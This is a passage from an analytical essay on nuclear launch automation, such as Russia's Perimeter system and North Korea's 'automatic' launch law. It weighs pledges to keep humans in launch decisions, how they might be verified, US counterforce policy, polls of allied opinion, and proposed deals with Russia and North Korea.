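Cheating on this pledge also takes very little equipment. One hidden computer could automate an entire force, whereas one hidden missile hardly matters under a treaty that limits each side to 400. Suppose a country declares 40 command posts, one of which contains a forbidden automatic link, and inspectors visit five at random each year. They have a 12.5% chance of visiting that post in a given year. If they would recognize the link one time in five, their chance of finding it is 2.5% a year. If the link is at an undeclared site, these visits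 cannot find it.

Partial checks are still possible. The easiest is for officers from each side to explain their launch procedures to the other: who has to act between an alert and a launch, who takes over if the leader dies, and which steps a machine performs. The UN resolution calls for something similar, though it lets states withhold information for national security reasons. Intelligence agencies could compare the explanation with what they see in exercises and what defectors tell them. If the Soviet Union had declared its procedures, American analysts might have realized sooner that the 1984 test of Perimeter's command rocket was not routine.

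States could go further and declare a physical step that only a person can perform. For example, crews might have to insert a part by hand before a silo missile could accept any launch signal. Visitors could see the part, and removing the requirement from hundreds of silos would take time and many workers. But Russia would give up Perimeter's reported ability to launch silo missiles without their crews, and those crews would also become targets. Both effects could deepen the fear of a disarming strike.

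Mutual visits have a precedent from the late 1990s, when General Eugene Habiger, then head of US Strategic Command, toured Russian missile bases and command posts, and Russian officers visited American ones. New visits could include a drill with a simulated alarm, in which the guests watch whether anything proceeds before the crew acts. The drill would show that the crew has a role, but it could not rule out a hidden way to bypass them, and the host would probably choose which post to show. Since New START expired, the two countries have not even had a treaty that lets inspectors onto missile bases, so they would have few existing arrangements to build on when negotiating visits to command posts.

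None of this is realistic for North Korea at present. As a smaller step, other states could ask Pyongyang to explain what "automatically" means in its law. If officers have to transmit the order, Kim Jong Un could say so without changing his launch procedures. He may prefer not to, because allied planners have more reason not to kill him if they think the strike might be automatic.

### What a frightened state's promise is worth

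A pledge adds a political penalty for automating to the inequality from the theory section. In that section's example, the nervous state gained retaliation worth 1% of the harm of a mistaken launch each year. If the machine added 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of such a launch, automating would leave the state ahead by 0.1% of that harm. If a mistaken launch would kill ten million people, that margin is equivalent to 10,000 lives a year. Few diplomatic embarrassments are that serious, especially if the state expects to keep the system secret.

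The pledge would matter even less in a crisis. If the perceived chance of attack rose from 2% to 20%, the state's margin in favor of automating would be about 90 times as large. A pledge can change the decision only when the state sees the options as nearly equal. That is more likely in a calm year, when officials are deciding whether to build the system, than in the week when a leader decides whether to switch it on.

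The pledge is weaker against states that automate as insurance against decapitation, because they can do it secretly, as the Soviet Union did. It is stronger against states that want to coerce their neighbors, because they have to reveal the automated system and so break the pledge in public. This is useful because restraint by the United States does least to reduce the coercive motive. If Russia had made the pledge jointly with China, an automated threat over Estonia would embarrass Beijing as well as anger NATO, and Putin might care more about Beijing's reaction. But a government already threatening nuclear war may not worry much about breaking another promise.

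An American pledge to keep humans in nuclear launch decisions lowers the chance that a machine in the United States starts a war by mistake. It does not reduce Russian or North Korean fears of an American attack, because a missile ordered by a president is just as dangerous to people in a bunker as one launched by a computer.

Washington could offer not to attack or hack Russia's nuclear command if Russia promised to keep a human crew in Perimeter and a person in every other launch decision. Each promise would make the other easier to keep, since people can control nuclear weapons in a war only if they and their communications survive. Neither government could fully verify that the other was keeping its promise. Russia would still have a practical reason to keep its crew, because it would gain less from a machine that might fire by mistake if it thought its leaders were more likely to survive.

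## What the United States and its allies would give up

American war planners would need new instructions before Washington could promise not to attack Russia's nuclear command. The president issues these instructions, known as employment guidance. They are secret, but the Pentagon sends Congress a summary. The latest public summary, the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), requires planners to "first and foremost, hold at risk what adversaries value most", which means being able to destroy it. They must also keep enough counterforce to reduce an opponent's ability to use nuclear weapons against the United States and its allies. They may not rely instead on a small force that threatens cities.

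The summary does not specify whether leaders are among the things adversaries value most, but a congressional commission's 2023 list of what the United States should be able to destroy begins with "key elements of their leadership". Kroenig and Rosenstein quote the list with approval in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*. Renouncing decapitation strikes would therefore probably change existing policy, though outsiders cannot tell how many war plans depend on them.

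### Damage limitation in the 2026 documents

The Trump administration released its National Defense Strategy on January 23, 2026 (CSIS, *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*). NIPP (2026) criticizes the strategy for devoting only a handful of sentences to nuclear forces. In one of them, the administration promises that the United States will never be "left vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". The strategy also describes North Korea's forces as a "clear and present danger of nuclear attack on the American Homeland" (quoted in Atlas Institute, 2026). Both statements leave the administration little room to make concessions to Kim Jong Un.

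Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy also describes South Korea as capable of taking "primary responsibility" for deterring the North with less American help. If Seoul takes on that job, it will value its missiles aimed at Kim more, and it will give up more by promising to spare him.

The document does, however, mention "escalation management", which means keeping a limited nuclear war from growing. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes that earlier strategies did not explicitly mention it. Escalation management requires someone on the other side who can order forces to stop, so it is hard to combine with killing the enemy's leaders early.

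The administration is also rewriting the employment guidance. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that there would be no formal Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. He is instead leading a classified "nuclear strategy review". Five people familiar with the review told NBC News that it emphasizes shorter-range tactical weapons for a regional war with Russia or China (excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News*, 2026). *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) recounts that NBC also reported the review would give less weight to damage limitation. Colby came close to accepting that change in public when he said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate".

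Ankit Panda told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026) that the administration seemed to be postponing the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at the same time. He did not expect it to give up damage limitation against either country, but the officials writing the guidance seem to value this capability less than many of its supporters in Congress do. An unnamed congressional staffer told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study "more out of line" with Trump's stated position.

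Russia would get little reassurance from the change. Colby says the Pentagon will not publish the review, and the law requires only that Congress receive a summary 60 days before the new guidance takes effect. The tactical weapons could also undercut any reassurance the guidance provides by giving Russia something new to fear. A Senate committee's draft defense bill would authorize new ground-launched nuclear missiles, which in eastern Europe could threaten Russian command posts with little warning, as the Pershing II once seemed to. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on November 24 the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans for tactical weapons. They argued that leaders may see low-yield weapons as more "usable".

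### The money

Restraint would leave the United States less protected, but it would probably save money. In *Optimal Deterrence*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Acton compares two estimates of American spending on nuclear weapons from 2023 to 2032. The government expected to spend $660 billion, including $355 billion on modernization. The Congressional Budget Office, allowing for the usual cost overruns, estimated $756 billion. The new land-based missile is now expected to cost 81% more to develop than originally budgeted.

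Most of that spending would continue under Acton's plan, because he wants to replace aging submarines and missiles. The savings would come from not enlarging the force. If the United States keeps aiming its weapons at Russian and Chinese ones, it needs more warheads each time either country adds some. It could deploy roughly 1,000 more fairly soon by putting more on existing missiles and reopening submarine launch tubes. Acton thinks further large increases would have to wait until at least the early 2040s, because American industry is already struggling to replace the present force. The United States would therefore give up very little before then by promising not to build those extra weapons.

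Limits on missile defense could save more money. The Pentagon requested $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), mostly through a separate spending bill that Congress may not pass. Since funding for interceptors in orbit is uncertain, the United States might do well to trade them away while Russia still takes them seriously.

### The dispute over what to threaten

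Matthew Kroenig and Jonathan Rosenstein argue for keeping an opponent's leaders, weapons and command network under threat. They say an attacker has to think harder about firing first if he might lose his remaining missiles. They also argue that dictators value their own survival, and the forces that secure it, more than they value their people, citing Vladimir Putin's willingness to accept enormous casualties in Ukraine. If deterrence fails, they add, striking the opponent's weapons could save American and allied lives. They recommend deploying more warheads and a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, defining Golden Dome's purpose and design more clearly, and keeping the option of using nuclear weapons first.

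Acton proposes that the United States stop targeting nuclear forces, command systems and leaders, and announce the change. To answer the point about what dictators value, he compares two hypothetical wars. In both, the United States destroys Russia's army and industry with nuclear weapons, and in the second it also destroys Russia's missiles. Losing the missiles hardly adds to the punishment, because Russia has already lost nearly everything they were meant to protect.

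This argument is persuasive about missiles but less so about leaders, since a dictator in a deep bunker may care more about his own survival than about his country's industry. A promise to spare him unless he uses nuclear weapons would preserve most of the threat against him.

Acton also suggests three limits on wartime conventional operations: keeping reconnaissance aircraft away from areas where mobile intercontinental missiles patrol, leaving alone missile submarines in their home waters, and sparing communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. He concedes that each would make the conventional war harder to win, and that only people with access to classified information can assess the loss. The limit on communications may hinder the United States and its allies most, since an adversary that keeps its command links can coordinate its air defenses and shoot down more planes.

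The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) likewise urges the Pentagon to abandon damage limitation, but it opposes Colby's additional tactical weapons, arguing that nobody can be sure a small nuclear war would stay small. Perkovich and Vaddi would keep the option of first use, but only to stop an attack that threatens the existence of the United States or an ally and that nothing else could stop. They worry that some allies would see a blanket promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a sign of weakening resolve.

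The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Acton and the two hawks, Kroenig and Rosenstein, all want to modernize the existing arsenal. Kroenig and Rosenstein think treaties that cap nuclear weapons are probably finished for now unless China joins one, but they still favor missile launch notifications.

### Counting expected warheads

Limits on counterforce and missile defense let more warheads land in a war, but they may make a mistaken launch less likely. One way to compare the two effects is to estimate how many warheads would land on the United States and its allies in an average year:

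expected arrivals = (chance of war × arrivals per war) + (chance of a mistaken launch × arrivals per mistake)

All the inputs below are invented. The opponent has a small arsenal and automates its launch system if the stronger side accepts no limits.

| | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of war | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Warheads landing in a war | 20 | 8 |
| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | 0.05% | 0.3% |
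| Warheads landing after a mistake | 20 | 15 |
| Expected arrivals a year | 0.110 | 0.085 |

Without limits, a first strike and interceptors together cut the number of the opponent's missiles that land in a war from 20 to 8. If the opponent launches by mistake, 15 still land, because there has been no first strike and only the interceptors reduce the number.

On these figures the stronger side does better without limits, even though a mistaken launch is six times as likely. The advantage of having no limits disappears if automation raises the chance of a mistake above about 0.47% a year. If limits also cut the risk of war from 0.5% to 0.4%, their total falls to 0.090 and that threshold drops to about 0.33%. Hawks would expect limits to make war more likely, because an opponent that feels safer might take more risks. If limits raised the chance of war to 0.6%, their total would be 0.130 and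 the threshold would rise to 0.6%.

The worst result comes when one side accepts limits and its opponent automates anyway. The restrained side then faces the 0.3% risk of a mistake with fewer interceptors, and expected arrivals rise to 0.160.

Nobody knows these inputs. No state has launched a nuclear missile by mistake in about 80 years of nuclear weapons, but that record only makes yearly risks above roughly 4% unlikely. It is too short to distinguish 0.3% from 0.47%, and the choice between the two columns depends on that difference. Planners can estimate how many warheads a strike would destroy, and they may give that figure more weight simply because they can estimate it. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would die in the opponent's country.

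For Russia, suppose 1,000 warheads would land in a war with limits and 800 without them, while a mistaken launch would land about 1,000 either way. With the same risks as before, the expected number of warheads landing is 5.5 a year with limits and 7.0 without. Limits now reduce the expected number unless the annual chance of a mistaken launch without them is below 0.15%. The case for restraint is stronger here because counterforce prevents only a fifth of the arrivals in a war, compared with three-fifths in the first example.

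### Allied confidence

People in Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw would share the risks of American restraint, and some of them already doubt American promises.

The Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) found that 80% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons in February 2026, the highest share the institute has recorded. Gallup Korea found 65% in favor and 30% against in August, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). The pollsters may have worded their questions differently, so the gap does not prove that support fell. Support crosses party lines, with 78% of the main opposition party's supporters and 60% of the ruling party's in favor. Even among people who did not think North Korea might start a war, 58% wanted nuclear weapons.

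Distrust of Washington does not explain support for a South Korean bomb very well. In the Asan poll, that support rose by almost four points in a year, while the share who thought the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose by about ten points, to 59.1%. Nearly half of respondents expected American nuclear help even if it put the United States itself in danger, according to the Korea Times.

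Acton argues that new American weapons reassure allies only briefly, because allies soon worry about the next missing capability. The Asan results fit that view, although a single year's change is weak evidence. They also suggest that a modest loss of confidence might not make many more South Koreans pro-nuclear, since most already are.

South Koreans' support for building nuclear weapons fell to 63% when Asan's poll mentioned international sanctions, and to 52.2% when it mentioned the withdrawal of American troops. Acton wants Washington to tell allies plainly that they will lose its protection if they build nuclear weapons. That warning could work in South Korea, where most people still believe in the protection. Washington has also tried an exchange. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* recounts that the Washington Declaration of 2023 created a group to consult Seoul on nuclear matters,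 and that American officials sought a written commitment that South Korea would stay non-nuclear. The same group would be a sensible place for the two governments to discuss a promise to spare Kim before he hears of it.

Japanese opinion is more cautious. Jiji Press' *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that only 16.7% agreed with a senior official who said Japan should have nuclear weapons, while 62.6% disagreed. How much confidence people express in the United States depends on the question. In a March 2026 survey reported in The Star's *74% of Japanese want stronger defence* (2026), 79% said the alliance deters attacks on Japan. A year earlier, 77% told the newspaper Asahi that they did not believe the United States would come to Japan's aid in a military crisis, according to Ryall's *Japan’s faith in US falters as ‘erratic’ Trump raises doubts*. Many people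 may hold both views, because the possibility of American intervention could deter an attacker even if the Japanese don't count on it.

The French research institute Ifri (2026) finds growing interest in Japan in nuclear sharing with the United States, which the government officially rejects, and a debate about whether to allow American nuclear weapons onto Japanese territory. ROLES, a University of Tokyo research program, found that public opposition to hosting them remains high. Restraint that left Japan's regional missile defenses in place would probably alarm Tokyo less than restraint that sent American ships home.

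Trust in the United States has fallen far in Poland, one of NATO's eastern members. In April 2026, 54.5% of Poles said they did not trust the United States as a guarantor of their security and 40.6% said they did, according to Polskie Radio's *Most Poles doubt U.S. is a stable security guarantor, poll shows* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Will Washington Lose a Model Ally in Europe?* cites a January poll in which only 29.9% called the United States a reliable ally. A narrow majority, 50.9%, now wants Poland to have its own nuclear weapons, according to Polskie Radio's *Poll shows narrow majority in Poland backs acquiring nuclear weapons, survey finds* (2026). In February, President Karol Nawrocki became the first senior Polish official to openly support starting work toward them, according to Bornio's *Poland Considers Developing Nuclear Program*.

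Acton's warning would matter less in Warsaw, because people who don't trust a guarantee have little to lose if it is withdrawn. An American deal with Moscow that removed missiles from Poland could also look like the abandonment many Poles expect, even if it made a mistaken Russian launch less likely. None of these polls measured how allies would react to such a deal, so allied governments' private views would be better evidence than anything now public.

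### A package for Russia and a package for North Korea

Counterforce protects the United States much less against Russia than it might against North Korea, so Washington can offer Moscow limits on US weapons without losing much protection. An offer to North Korea should concentrate on Kim's safety and leave most US weapons in place.

The United States could promise not to attack or hack Russia's leaders or nuclear command. The promise should hold even after a limited Russian nuclear strike, because Russia would still have thousands of warheads and cutting Moscow's links to its forces could help trigger the Perimeter retaliatory launch system. NATO would also keep ground-launched missiles, their ammunition and their prepared bases out of an agreed zone near Russia, and the United States would not test interceptors in space.

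Washington and Seoul could renounce attacks on North Korea's leadership unless the North used nuclear weapons first. They could also stop rehearsing such attacks and disband the South Korean special brigade trained for them. They would keep their conventional weapons for striking launchers, and the United States would keep its existing interceptors.

| | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Weaker conventional defense of Poland and the Baltic states; no early interception from orbit | No attack on Kim during a conventional invasion or just before a nuclear launch |
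| Who bears it | NATO's eastern members | Mostly South Korea |
| Time needed to reverse it | Weeks or longer for the missiles, years for interceptors in orbit, a day for the promise | Probably months for the brigade, the next exercise for the drills, a day for the promise |
| What the opponent can see | Empty missile bases and the absence of space tests | Canceled drills and a disbanded unit, but no target lists |
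| Return to ask for | A matching missile zone, a human crew in Perimeter and an explanation of launch procedures | An answered military telephone line, launch notices and an explanation of "automatically" |

Under the Russian package, Moscow would give more in return because it has more to offer and, through satellites, more ways to check what it receives. A matching zone would have to cover Kaliningrad (the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania) and, if Russian missiles were there, Belarus. Otherwise, Poland would give up missiles and still have Russian ones next door. NATO could partly offset the loss with more troops and air defenses in Poland and the Baltic states. The ban on space tests is the most urgent part of the package because flight tests of the interceptors are due in 2027.

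North Korea's side of the bargain is deliberately small, because asking Kim to dismantle his arsenal in exchange for canceled drills would end the talks. He would give up almost nothing by keeping a telephone line working, and the allies would know within a day if he stopped answering.

In the first arrivals example, the North Korean package is meant to reduce mistaken launches without giving up the protection that cuts arrivals in a war to eight. If it halved the risk of a mistaken launch from 0.3% to 0.15%, which is a guess, expected arrivals would fall from 0.085 to about 0.063. If Kim's survival also let two more warheads land in a war, expected arrivals would be about 0.073, still below 0.085. But the promise would not protect his launchers, so he would still have a reason to fire early in a crisis.

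South Korea would have to be a full party to this package. The United States now holds wartime control of South Korean troops, and President Lee wants it transferred to Seoul before his term ends in 2030. After a transfer, an American promise about what those troops would do to Kim would be even less reliable without South Korea's own commitment.

### Rewarding threats to automate

Either package could teach governments that they can win concessions by frightening Washington. If North Korea writes automatic nuclear launch into law and the allies then promise to spare its leader, other states might claim to have automatic launch systems too, whether or not they had built them. The survey of British MPs suggests that such threats may have some influence. Any president who made the offer would also have to reconcile it with his own strategy's promise never to be vulnerable to nuclear blackmail.

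Concessions could encourage blackmail, but the risk depends largely on what the allies concede and when. A blackmailer would want something like Estonia or an end to sanctions, which neither package offers. The allies can make their offers in calm periods and refuse to discuss them under threat. They can also withdraw the concessions from any state that automates. They could enforce that condition only partly, because outsiders can't inspect the software, so they should tie each concession to something they can observe, such as whether a missile base is empty or the state answers a hotline call.

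Arms control rewards states for having something to trade. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up its SS-20s in exchange for the United States giving up its Pershing IIs, which made NATO safer. The United States would have reason to want most of the package with Russia even if nobody had built Perimeter, since the missile zone would also slow a crisis that began for some other reason.

The objection is harder to answer for North Korea. Kim published his threat first, and he would surely tell his generals that it had worked. But refusing him on principle would leave him with the fear that makes an automatic response attractive. The allies can limit what he gains by pausing decapitation drills first and making the formal promise only after North Korea has answered the telephone for some months. If he demanded more instead, they could resume the drills at the next exercise.
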